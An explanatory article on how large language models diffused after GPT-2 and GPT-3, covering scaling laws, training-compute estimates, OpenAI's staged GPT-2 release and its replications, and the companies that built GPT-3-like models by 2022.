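# How large language models spread across organisations after GPT-2 and GPT-3, and what this means for governance and safety

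## Language models, scale and the ways a model can spread

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. It estimates which piece of text comes next in a passage, and by repeating that step it can write an essay, answer a question or produce computer code. The American company OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and GPT-3 in May 2020. The two models differed mainly in size. Other organisations soon had similar models, and Ben Cottier traced how they got them in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies finished in late 2022. By his account, DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3 within seven months, and after 23 months Meta was offering researchers a model about as good as GPT-3.

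Diffusion is the spread of trained models, code, data and methods from one organisation to others. How language models work affects what other organisations need to catch up with a developer and what that developer can withhold.

### Tokens, weights and training

Language models work with pieces of text called tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and counted about 1.4 tokens per word in their collection of web text. To generate text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. The program then picks a likely one, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

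The program computes those probabilities through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are the model's parameters, or weights. People usually say "parameters" when they count them and "weights" when they talk about storing, copying or stealing them. The US telecommunications agency NTIA defines weights as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine its output. At two bytes per number, GPT-3's 175 billion weights take up 350 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Anyone with that file and enough hardware can run and alter the model without asking its developer.

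Training sets the model's weights, which start out random. The computer runs real text through the model, which predicts each next token, and scores the predictions with the loss. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A model that gave the right token a 10% chance scores 2.3 on it, and one that gave it 20% scores 1.6, so lower is better. The computer then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, and repeats the process with more text.

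Pretraining trains a model on a huge and varied body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples chosen for one purpose, such as translated sentences or answered questions. Each stage produces its own set of weights, so a developer can publish either the pretrained or the fine-tuned version and withhold the other.

### GPT-2, GPT-3 and learning from the prompt

*Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI trained solely to predict the next word in the text of 8 million web pages. The model also learned to do some translation, summarising and question answering, though far less well than specialised systems. About half its samples on familiar subjects were reasonable, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

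GPT-3 was a much larger version of GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept GPT-2's design, a type of neural network called a transformer, with one change to how its layers connect each token to earlier ones. They raised the parameter count to 175 billion and trained the model on 300 billion tokens, a little over 200 billion words at Kaplan's ratio. About 60% of that text came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They also trained seven smaller versions, from 125 million parameters up, on the same number of tokens to show the effect of size alone.

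Brown and colleagues drew attention with a new way of giving the model a task. Until then the standard method was fine-tuning, which takes thousands of labelled examples or more for every new task. They instead kept the model's weights unchanged and put examples into the prompt, the text that the user gives the model. They called this few-shot learning, which typically uses 10 to 100 examples. One-shot learning uses a single example, and zero-shot learning uses only an instruction.

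One test of GPT-3 was to predict the last word of a passage. A language model has no information that the passage ends there, so it spreads its probability over words that would continue the sentence. A few-shot prompt fixes this by starting with solved cases, such as "Alice was friends with Bob. Alice went to visit her friend ____", followed by an arrow and the answer "Bob". It ends with an unsolved case, "George bought some baseball equipment, a ball, a glove, and a ____", followed only by an arrow. The most likely continuation is then a single word that fits the gap. GPT-3 got 86.4% right with few-shot prompts and 76.2% with no examples, against 68% for the best earlier system. It did worse with exactly one example than with none, perhaps because one example is too few to show the pattern. Some of the test passages had appeared in the training text, but GPT-3 still scored 86.0% on those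 that had not.

GPT-3's results were uneven. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, it scored 29.9% with examples in the prompt, while a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task scored 36.6%. GPT-2 had scored 4%. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) described the ability to work from few or no examples as mostly absent in GPT-2, so people probably could not have judged GPT-3's usefulness by trying GPT-2.

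### How much computing a model takes

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model. A simple rule gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The rule leaves out the attention operation, in which a transformer relates tokens to one another, because it typically adds less than 10% to the computation for models like these.

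For GPT-3, the product is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10²³ because they use the exact parameter count, 174.6 billion. A machine doing a million billion operations per second would take about ten years to do this many.

The same amount of compute can train quite different models, because a larger N can be offset by a smaller D. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 is more than seven times larger than RoBERTa-Large, an earlier text model, but took a similar amount of compute to train. The last row of the table, which also fits the rule, is an example from the European Commission's guidelines on AI models, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

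| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 355 million | 2,000 billion | 4.3 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3, 2.7B version | 2.65 billion | 300 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3, 13B version | 12.85 billion | 300 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 | 174.6 billion | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Commission's "Model A" | 3.8 billion | 3,300 billion | 7.5 × 10²² |

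A follower that knows a model's size and the length of its training can use the rule to estimate how much computing it would take to build another.

### The scaling laws

Why spend that much on one model? The case for it came from Kaplan and colleagues, a group mostly at OpenAI, four months before GPT-3. They trained many transformers, ranging from under a thousand parameters to 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens, and recorded the loss each one reached. The results fell on smooth curves. With plenty of data and training time, the loss depended on size like this:

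L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. The formula gives a loss of about 2.3 for a model of GPT-2's size and about 1.6 for one of GPT-3's size, so the typical probability assigned to the right token rises from around 10% to around 20%. Similar formulas relate loss to the amount of data and to training compute. The shape of the network had little effect, and a 6-layer model came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer one with GPT-2's dimensions. Increasing size, data and compute lowered the loss a great deal, provided they grew together. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compares them to the ingredients of a chemical reaction, where a shortage of one limits the effect of the others.

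The returns are steady but small. With an exponent of 0.05 for compute, ten times the computing lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss would take roughly a million times as much. Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that, as compute grows, most of the increase should go to larger models and comparatively little to more data. OpenAI followed that advice when it trained GPT-3. The later Chinchilla scaling law shifted the balance towards data.

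The curves cannot keep falling forever, because language is partly unpredictable. The 2020 paper estimated that its formulas must fail at or before about 10,000 petaflop/s-days of compute (one such day is 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations), though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. GPT-3 used 3,640. Brown and colleagues saw at most a slight departure from the trend, even though GPT-3 extended the curve two orders of magnitude past the earlier data.

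Nobody has a settled explanation for why cross-entropy loss follows a power law. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) still treats the question as open, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes scaling laws as local fits to data, with slopes that can differ from one setting to another. Developers can plan a training run despite this. The harder problem is that they cannot tell from a lower loss which abilities a model will gain. Ganguli and colleagues give the example of three-digit addition, where models of the GPT-3 family with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the full model got 80%. An organisation that used the same training method in 2020 could therefore forecast its model's loss quite well, but had little basis for predicting how well the model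 would do arithmetic.

### What spreads, and by which route

Several things can pass from one developer to another, together or separately. The simplest is an idea, such as the knowledge that a very large text predictor works. Next are the details of the method. The GPT-3 paper lists the number of layers, the learning rate, the batch size and the mix of training text, which other developers would otherwise have to find by experiment. The training code, the data and the weights can also be passed on. In February 2019, OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and released a much smaller model, but withheld the full model's weights, the dataset and the training code.

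A customer can have access to a model without holding its weights, by sending it text over the internet and getting text back. Sometimes the customer can even fine-tune the model this way. The developer can cut off a customer's access, but it can't stop someone who has downloaded the weights from using them.

Cottier studied four routes by which a model can spread. The simplest is open publication, where the developers make something available to everyone or agree to its release. Another is replication, where a different group trains a new model from random weights, with the same architecture as an existing one, and gets within 2% of its performance on the same tests. Cottier admits that this margin is somewhat arbitrary, and it affects which models count as replications. Meta's OPT-175B, which was built to replicate GPT-3, only just qualifies because it scored about 2% worse on average over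 14 benchmarks.

Incremental research is a looser form of diffusion, in which a group makes a fairly small change to a known method and gets a comparable or better model without intending to copy any particular one. Cottier counts this as diffusion, even though no model is passed on, because a group able to do it could probably have replicated the original as well. Such projects do seem to show which groups have the capability, but they are weaker evidence of influence, because some of these groups might have built the same thing if GPT-3 had never appeared.

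The fourth route is multiple discovery, in which two groups reach the same result independently, often from the same earlier work. Strictly speaking, nothing spreads between them. But multiple discovery matters for every decision to withhold a result, because secrecy gains little time if a rival is about to find the same thing.

The case studies left out leaks, espionage and extortion because Cottier found no sign that they had played a part so far. But the study relied largely on papers, public code and interviews, which would be unlikely to reveal a theft, since thieves have good reason to hide it. The finding is best read as covering the visible spread of these models up to 2022.

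Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. It is not a separate category among the four. It resembles replication in that the follower does its own training, but the new model can be much smaller than the original and have a different design. The follower needs access only to the original's outputs, so a developer is exposed to distillation even if it never releases its model's weights.

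In practice, a team may combine these routes by downloading one group's code, copying another's published settings and training on data that a third has collected. Cottier calls the result a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of tools, datasets and smaller models helps others build a model that its developer kept closed.

### What counts as a GPT-3-like model

To decide which followers have caught up, Cottier uses the term "GPT-3-like model" for a densely activated neural network trained with at least 10²³ FLOP of compute to predict text one token after another. "Densely activated" means that the whole network works on every token. The definition therefore excludes mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token and so need less computing than their size suggests. It also excludes image generators and text models trained to fill gaps in a passage. The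 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 falls short of the compute threshold by a factor of four. Two of the nine models in the case studies did not meet the definition, but Cottier included them because the failed attempts were informative.

Compute serves as a proxy for ability here because outsiders can usually estimate it, while test scores from different papers and for different languages are hard to compare. The proxy is imperfect because developers can waste compute and better methods need less of it. Cottier estimates that training a GPT-3 equivalent following the Chinchilla law cuts the compute needed to about a third, or roughly 10²³ FLOP. This is right at the threshold for a GPT-3-like model, so with any further gain in efficiency, a model could match GPT-3 without counting as GPT-3-like.

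The European Commission's *General FAQ* has since used the same number, 10²³ FLOP, as one sign that a model is general-purpose. It describes this amount of compute as typical for a model with one billion parameters trained on a large dataset. By the 6ND rule, a model of that size would need training on about 17 trillion tokens to reach that much compute, more than fifty times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

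## GPT-2: withholding a model while publishing the method

GPT-2 is far too small to count as a GPT-3-like model, but much of the argument over withholding language models began with it. Two master's students published a full-size copy six months after OpenAI announced the model and withheld its weights.

### Four releases in nine months

When OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper in February 2019, it released only the smallest of the model's four versions, which had 124 million parameters compared with the largest version's 1.5 billion. The company feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email and automate abuse on social media. It called the decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure", but acknowledged in the same announcement that some researchers could already reproduce the model. OpenAI hoped to limit how many groups would do so at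 first, and to give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI settled on a "staged release" of larger and larger versions only in May. It published the 355-million-parameter version that month, the 774-million one in August and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that larger versions generally write more coherently, so releasing a smaller one first let OpenAI study how people used it before deciding about the next. By November other groups had released larger models, and the full GPT-2 offered little that people couldn't get elsewhere. OpenAI still finished the schedule, to give future developers a complete test case of staged release, according to its *GPT-2 1.5B release*.

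Meanwhile, four academic partners studied the larger versions under contract. They could not pass the model on or use it commercially, and they had to show OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. They gave the model the opening of a real New York Times article, generated 20 continuations with each version and picked the three or four most readable. Readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger versions scored around 75%, statistically similar to the real article. Because hand-picking makes a model look better than it is, Kreps and McCain ran a second study with an automatic filter. The 774-million version differed less from the largest version than from the 355-million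 one, which made the final release look like a smaller step than the one before it. Readers also tended to explain away errors when a story seemed plausible.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it picked up the nuances of each ideology fairly quickly.

### Who might misuse it

Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible misusers into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier was people with little of either, motivated by ideology or curiosity. The middle tier was programmers who could build a malicious product, such as a spam tool. The top tier was "advanced persistent threats", the security industry's name for skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, some of them state-sponsored.

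OpenAI monitored public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It found some people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but they showed little understanding of machine learning and nobody was clearly misusing the model. These discussions had declined by mid-May. Programmers had used GPT-2 to build Reddit and Discord bots. Malicious groups could in principle have adopted these bots, but OpenAI saw little immediate risk of a finished malicious product.

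This kind of monitoring can't detect the top tier, which Solaiman and colleagues thought most likely to have both the resources and the motivation. They also knew that several governments had experimented with language models. The monitoring supports a fairly narrow conclusion that amateurs were not rushing to misuse the versions they could download. It is weak evidence about the full model, because the public did not have that model for most of the period.

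### The copies

Other groups built similar models throughout the nine months. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, according to its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a GPT-2-style model trained to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it. At first they withheld the large versions from the public but gave some researchers early access. NVIDIA trained Megatron, an 8.3-billion-parameter model whose code other developers later used. Salesforce released CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model that users steer with codes for the kind of text they want, such as a news story or a review.

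Two student projects set out to copy GPT-2 itself, with very different results.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, had never worked with transformers or with TPUs, Google's chips for machine learning, before trying to replicate GPT-2. According to Leahy's *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), the project took about 200 hours of work, €600–800 and a week of training on a machine more powerful than OpenAI's. Google provided the machine free through a research programme. Leahy planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone offered a convincing reason not to. An hour's conversation with three OpenAI researchers didn't change Leahy's mind, but a later one with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust* (2019), Leahy argues that someone will eventually create something truly dangerous, and that researchers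 need to get used to respecting one another's safety concerns before that happens.

By then Leahy also knew that the copy was poor. Leahy's *Addendum* (2019) compares the two models by perplexity, which goes up as a model gives lower probabilities to the right words. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, GPT-2 scored 8.6 and the copy 109. These scores correspond roughly to giving the right word a 12% chance and a 0.9% chance. On a set of Wikipedia articles, the scores were 18.7 and 43.8. Leahy doubted that the copy was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download, and later agreed that withholding the copy was mostly symbolic.

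The GPT-2 paper left out some training details. Leahy was unsure how OpenAI had varied the learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. He also collected somewhat different text and used a different algorithm for adjusting the weights, because the standard one needed too much memory. He believed the faults were easy to fix, but did not go on to fix them.

Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling, did much better. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues adapted Grover's code to GPT-2's training task, keeping nearly all of its settings. They rebuilt the training text from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, following the outline in OpenAI's paper. Google supplied them, too, with cloud computing, which they valued at about $50,000. In August 2019, after OpenAI had released its 774-million-parameter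 version, they published the weights of their 1.5-billion-parameter model. They reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most datasets, but the comparison is approximate because OpenAI did not answer their questions about how it had run its tests.

Both projects had OpenAI's paper and free hardware. The Brown students also had working code for a model of the same type, written by a group that had itself been cautious about releasing weights. Their reuse of that code was a small diffusion cascade. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest tested code and settings mattered more than extra computing power.

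### What the delay could and could not do

The day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Jeremy Howard of the research and teaching group fast.ai estimated the cost of copying it in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019). GPT-2's predecessor had taken eight GPUs (graphics processors) a month to train. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so Howard reasoned that training it should take 80 GPUs a month, for about $50,000 in rent and perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected a copy to take at least a couple of months. He also argued that the hard part of developing a technology is usually showing that a problem can be solved, and OpenAI had already done that in public.

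On this view, withholding the weights gains only as much time as a competent group needs to repeat the work. The Brown students said they published partly to make that point. AVID (2023), a public database of AI vulnerabilities, lists their copy as proof that a skilled bad actor with enough computing power could have done the same. Solaiman and colleagues largely agreed, writing that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy once OpenAI had described GPT-2 and released the small version, because motivated people could replicate the results.

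The delay restricted people who lacked money or skill, and Solaiman and colleagues expected it to work mainly on the lower two tiers. Howard saw this as a drawback, because a foreign government could easily find $100,000 for a disinformation campaign, while many of the small organisations that might study or counter one could not. Whether the delay helped therefore depends partly on whether it shut out more spammers or more defenders, which nobody measured. Howard couldn't decide whether OpenAI should have released the model.

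The nine months' most concrete gain was research on detection. In May OpenAI published a simple detector that distinguished GPT-2's text from human web text with 88% accuracy for the smallest version and 74% for the largest, where guessing would get 50%. By November it had a detector based on RoBERTa that was about 95% accurate on the largest version. Detectors trained on a large model's text also caught text from smaller models, but those trained on a smaller model's text worked less well on larger ones. Defenders therefore needed samples from the full model, and OpenAI had published some in May without releasing the weights.

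Output samples alone could not cover every case a detector might face. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on Amazon reviews and used the original model as the detector, accuracy was 76%, compared with 83–85% for text from the unaltered model. Outsiders can run that sort of test freely only if they have the weights. Grover's developers argued for releasing large models because such models help with defence.

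OpenAI measured its detector's 95% accuracy on equal numbers of human and synthetic passages, but the detector would be less useful where synthetic text is rare. If only one post in a hundred were synthetic, and the detector misjudged 5% of each kind, humans would have written about five in six of the flagged posts. Solaiman and colleagues expected online platforms to keep relying heavily on metadata, such as how quickly someone writes and how many accounts share an internet address.

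The value of the agreements and norms is harder to judge. Each agreement took extensive negotiation, and OpenAI concluded that no standard version would suit every partner, though it published a template. It also began a project on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits, and Salesforce used an early version of the resulting process when it released CTRL. Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, kept some of its own models private. Leahy's change of mind shows that an appeal to norms could persuade someone, but the model he withheld had little capacity for harm, and the students who had the good copy published theirs.

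Before the announcement, OpenAI did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would publish similar systems, and afterwards it mostly failed to find out how replication attempts were going. A developer in that position cannot tell how much time it will gain by withholding a model.

### The charge of hype

According to Howard, the reaction from academic language researchers was mostly negative. They saw GPT-2 as a larger version of a model OpenAI had published months earlier, with no new algorithm, and many concluded that the company was withholding it for publicity. The digital-rights group EFF made the narrower complaint that, whether or not OpenAI was right to withhold the model, it had hinted at dangers without backing them up.

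The first objection understates how much the text had improved. A former OpenAI intern, writing in KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), remembered searching a dialogue system's output in late 2016 for a single plausible sentence, whereas GPT-2 could write a whole story about English-speaking unicorns. As for motive, OpenAI had said in its charter almost a year earlier that it expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing. The policy therefore predates the launch, although OpenAI may also have wanted publicity.

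EFF's complaint holds up better. OpenAI published most of its evidence on persuasion and detection months after the warning, and its own staff attributed the forum discussions of misuse to the press coverage. Jack Clark, who helped make the decision at OpenAI, looked back on it in a 2024 essay that the programmer Simon Willison quotes in *13 posts tagged "gpt-2"*. Clark still thought that well-founded warnings about AI eventually come true, but admitted that people have been bad at predicting when, on what scale and how severely.

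### What a GPT-2 costs now

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 TPU chips for 168 hours, which would cost about $43,000 at the 2019 price of $8 per chip per hour. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, has since greatly reduced that cost.

| Date | Model | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | GPT-2, OpenAI's original | $43,000 |
| August 2019 | OpenGPT-2 | about $50,000 |
| July 2024 | Full-size reproduction with llm.c | $672 |
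| January 2026 | nanochat model with a higher benchmark score | $73 |
| March 2026 | nanochat model with a higher benchmark score | $48 |

The 2024 run was a reproduction in the ordinary sense. Karpathy used llm.c, a compact training program, to train a model with GPT-2's full parameter count in 24 hours on one machine with eight H100 GPUs, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). With a later program, *nanochat* (2025), Karpathy aims to beat GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests, using any suitable design and training text. The last two rows therefore give the price of reaching GPT-2's measured ability with models that are quite different from GPT-2.

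Karpathy (2026), in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, attributes a roughly 600-fold fall in training cost over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, to better chips, software, algorithms and training text. On spare cloud capacity, the March run would cost closer to $15. Karpathy's *Leaderboard* (2026) lists a faster run on 9 March, which took 1.80 hours and used improvements that an AI system had found on its own by experimenting on a smaller model. At $24 an hour, that run would cost about $43, a thousandth of the original cost.

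The benchmark is noisy at this level. Karpathy ran the earlier March recipe seven times, and three of the models scored below GPT-2. The prices also exclude failed experiments and the labour of running them, but Karpathy has published the code and settings, so anyone repeating the work can avoid most of that expense.

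## GPT-3: how one result redirected other laboratories

A pair of students could not have copied GPT-3, because it had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and OpenAI published neither the weights nor the software that divided the training among its GPUs. Most of the organisations that built comparable models over the next two years were companies with their own computing power, text and engineers. Google and its sister company DeepMind already had all three when the GPT-3 paper came out in May 2020, but they lacked good evidence that spending millions of dollars on one language model would pay off.

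### Why Google and DeepMind had not built it first

Google had invented the transformer and designed its own chips for training. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models there, told Cottier that labs like Google clearly had the resources to build an equivalent of GPT-3 before OpenAI did, but was less sure that it would have been a priority. Cottier concluded in the summary for Rethink Priorities that the bottleneck for both companies seems to have been insight into how well scaling worked.

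DeepMind caught up with GPT-3 before Google did, which supports this. DeepMind finished training Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Gopher beat the best earlier results, including those of GPT-3, on 81% of the tasks in DeepMind's comparison. By Cottier's estimate, Google took about 18 months to finish PaLM, its first model clearly better than GPT-3. A shortage of hardware can hardly explain why Google was slower, because DeepMind had trained Gopher in a Google data centre. DeepMind had been more interested in scaling up language models. Geoffrey Irving, who joined it from OpenAI in October 2019, told Cottier that this work began soon after he arrived. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, because PaLM has 540 billion parameters and the company could presumably have matched GPT-3 sooner with a smaller model.

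Kaplan and colleagues had published their scaling laws in January 2020, before GPT-3, but had tested no model larger than GPT-2. A reader could reasonably doubt that the curves would hold for a model a hundred times bigger, or that a lower loss would make a model more useful. OpenAI settled those doubts by training GPT-3, which was expensive. Rivals could then act on the result without having the weights or the code. A researcher at an AI safety lab told Cottier that several groups had been training larger models every few months, with better and better results, but that not everyone recognised scale as the main reason.

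Cottier concludes that the attention a result gets affects diffusion as much as its publication does. DeepMind and Google could both read the January paper, but neither had matched OpenAI's bet by May.

### Predictable returns and the case for spending

Ganguli and colleagues work at Anthropic, an AI company, and several of them previously helped build GPT-3 at OpenAI. They give economic, scientific and prestige motives for developing such models.

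The economic motive follows from the scaling laws, which let a developer forecast a large model's loss from smaller, cheaper models, and from the 6ND rule, which estimates the compute needed to train it and hence its approximate cost. If a valuable product improves smoothly as the loss falls, the developer can also estimate the return. Ganguli and colleagues say this "de-risks" the investment, because a known sum buys a fairly predictable improvement, whereas most speculative research needs an open-ended sum for an uncertain improvement. They add that predictability makes the spending easier to justify inside a large institution.

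As a hypothetical example, suppose a training run costs $10 million and a company gives it a one-in-five chance of producing a useful model. The company needs a payoff of $50 million to break even on average. If a rival's success raises those odds to four in five, a payoff of $12.5 million is enough. Many more companies can then justify the project, even though its cost and the value of the product haven't changed.

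In a small demonstration, Ganguli and colleagues used language models of different sizes as recommendation systems, which suggest products or films to customers. They gave the models very little information about the task, and the larger the model, the better it did. A company could use this trend to estimate what a bigger model would be worth.

Other abilities improve abruptly, as GPT-3's arithmetic did. Google tested a family of models on writing short programs, and the share of correct programs rose from 6% to 13% when the size roughly doubled, from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters. The share had barely changed over the previous hundredfold increase in size, so the smaller models would have given a start-up little reason to plan a programming tool. Ganguli and colleagues accept that nobody can predict which applications will succeed, but argue that a developer can rely on the average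 across many. A search company with hundreds of possible uses for a model can rely on that average more than a start-up with one product can.

The scientific motive is that researchers need large models to study what they can do in fields such as medicine, education and law. Researchers can also use the scaling laws to compare algorithms, by checking whether a new method gets a lower loss from the same amount of computing or data. Developers also gain prestige from very large models, which can help them attract scarce researchers, sell unrelated services and serve national pride.

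Ganguli and colleagues arrived at these motives by reasoning rather than by surveying developers, but the models that followed GPT-3 fit the list quite well. NVIDIA, which sells the chips used for training, helped build one of the largest. Companies in South Korea and China built models for their own languages. Because GPT-3 was trained mostly on English, they could offer a better product in those languages as well as claim a national first.

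### Thirteen models in little more than two years

Cottier searched for every GPT-3-like model disclosed by 1 September 2022 and found 13, including GPT-3. Most of the training end dates are estimates.

| Model | Developer | Country | Finished training | Disclosed | Weights in late 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | US | about October 2019 | May 2020 | Withheld |
| Gopher | DeepMind | UK | December 2020 | December 2021 | Withheld |
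| HyperCLOVA | Naver | South Korea | about May 2021 | May 2021 | Withheld |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs | Israel | about June 2021 | August 2021 | Withheld |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | US | about July 2021 | October 2021 | Withheld |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | China | about July 2021 | October 2021 | Withheld |
| LaMDA-PT | Google | US | before September 2021 | September 2021 | Withheld |
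| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, with Peng Cheng Laboratory | China | about September 2021 | December 2021 | Withheld |
| PaLM | Google | US | about November 2021 | April 2022 | Withheld |
| OPT-175B | Meta | US | January 2022 | May 2022 | On request, for researchers |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | UK | by March 2022 | March 2022 | Withheld |
| BLOOM | BigScience, led by Hugging Face | France, with contributors elsewhere | July 2022 | July 2022 | Free to download |
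| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI | China | by August 2022 | August 2022 | On request |

For almost two years after the GPT-3 paper, no developer on the list shared its weights, so an organisation that wanted its own model of this kind had to train one. The nine models disclosed between GPT-3 and OPT-175B were all incremental research. A larger model, or one in another language, was more useful to their developers than a duplicate and easier to present as new research.

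The announcements clustered in the second half of 2021. In *GPT-3 is No Longer the Only Game in Town*, a Last Week in AI article written late that year, Andrey Kurenkov, then a doctoral student at Stanford, counted about half a dozen models at least as large as GPT-3. More than 2,000 papers had already cited the GPT-3 paper. Kurenkov cautioned that having more parameters did not necessarily make the newer models better.

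The dates of disclosure give a misleading order. To the public, Naver was the first to follow OpenAI, in May 2021. DeepMind had finished Gopher five months before that, and kept it quiet for a year. The size of DeepMind's lag therefore depends on which dates one compares:

- From the GPT-3 paper to the end of Gopher's training, it was 7 months.
- From one paper to the other, it was 19 months.
- From the end of GPT-3's training to the end of Gopher's, it was about 14 months, if Cottier's low-confidence guess of October 2019 for GPT-3 is right.

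The 7-month figure shows how fast a well-equipped rival could respond once it knew the result. The 14-month figure is a better measure of how far DeepMind was behind OpenAI technically. Anyone relying on published papers would have seen only the 19-month delay, which was partly deliberate because developers wanted to hold back wide access to the models.

### Near misses and gaps in the list

PanGu-alpha, from Huawei and several Chinese partners, is one of two well-known models missing because they fell short of Cottier's threshold of 10²³ FLOP. It had 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but was trained on only about 40 billion tokens, compared with GPT-3's 300 billion. The 6ND rule gives 6 × 207 billion × 40 billion, or 5 × 10²² FLOP, about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute. Ganguli and colleagues include PanGu-alpha in their timeline, which selects models by parameter count. Cottier's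 threshold is the better test here, because a model with many parameters can still perform poorly if it is trained on too little data.

GPT-NeoX-20B is harder to classify. EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that Connor Leahy co-founded after the GPT-2 episode, set out to replicate GPT-3 but lacked the computing power, so in February 2022 it released this 20-billion-parameter model instead. Cottier estimates its training compute at 9.3 × 10²² FLOP, 7% below the threshold, although such estimates can easily be wrong by a factor of two. It is left out mainly because it performed clearly worse than GPT-3.

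HyperCLOVA might not belong on the list. One public database gives its training compute as 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, too little to qualify, but applying the 6ND rule to Naver's announcement gives 6.9 × 10²³. Cottier settled on 5 × 10²³ and was only 50% confident that the model was as powerful as GPT-3. LaMDA-PT met the compute threshold but probably performed worse than GPT-3.

The list may also omit some models, since Cottier warns that the database behind the project is incomplete and does not always use the most reliable sources. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model, which Ganguli and colleagues used in their experiments, is not on the list. It would have crossed the threshold if Anthropic had trained it on about 320 billion tokens, only slightly more than GPT-3's total. Secret government models would not appear either. The list is a reasonable minimum count of the organisations that could train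 such a model by 2022.

### Companies pull away from universities

Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company, volunteer group or government laboratory had built a GPT-3-like model on its own by then. Each of the 13 models seems to have involved a company that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million. Zhipu.AI paid for the computers that Tsinghua University used to train GLM-130B, and BLOOM combined a French public supercomputer with engineers from Hugging Face and volunteers from many institutions.

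Around 2012, a graduate student trained AlexNet, one of the largest AI models of its day, on a desktop computer with two GPUs for a few thousand dollars. Ganguli and colleagues found that the computing power used in the largest AI experiments had since grown more than 300,000-fold, while the share of these results that came from universities had fallen sharply. When they wrote in 2022, the largest language models that anyone could download for free had 6, 11 and 20 billion parameters. Academics could use some larger models, but usually only through an interface that a company controlled and might charge for.

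The gap affects safety research as well as academic careers. Some abilities and some harmful behaviour appear only in large models, so a university group limited to small ones may miss them. Ganguli and colleagues proposed publicly funded computing for academics and pointed out that science funding already covers much more expensive equipment. The Large Hadron Collider cost about $5 billion, compared with $1 million to $10 million for a model like GPT-3. By that standard, a university consortium could have afforded a model like GPT-3 in 2022, two years after companies had built one. It would also have needed a shared facility and a team of engineers, which physicists have long had but most language researchers lacked.

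### Would rivals have done it anyway?

The dozen similar models that followed GPT-3 do not prove that it caused them, because the scaling laws were public, chips were improving and language models had been growing for years. Cottier combined three estimates to try to work out when people in the field would have expected a model like GPT-3 to arrive, judging by what they knew just before it appeared.

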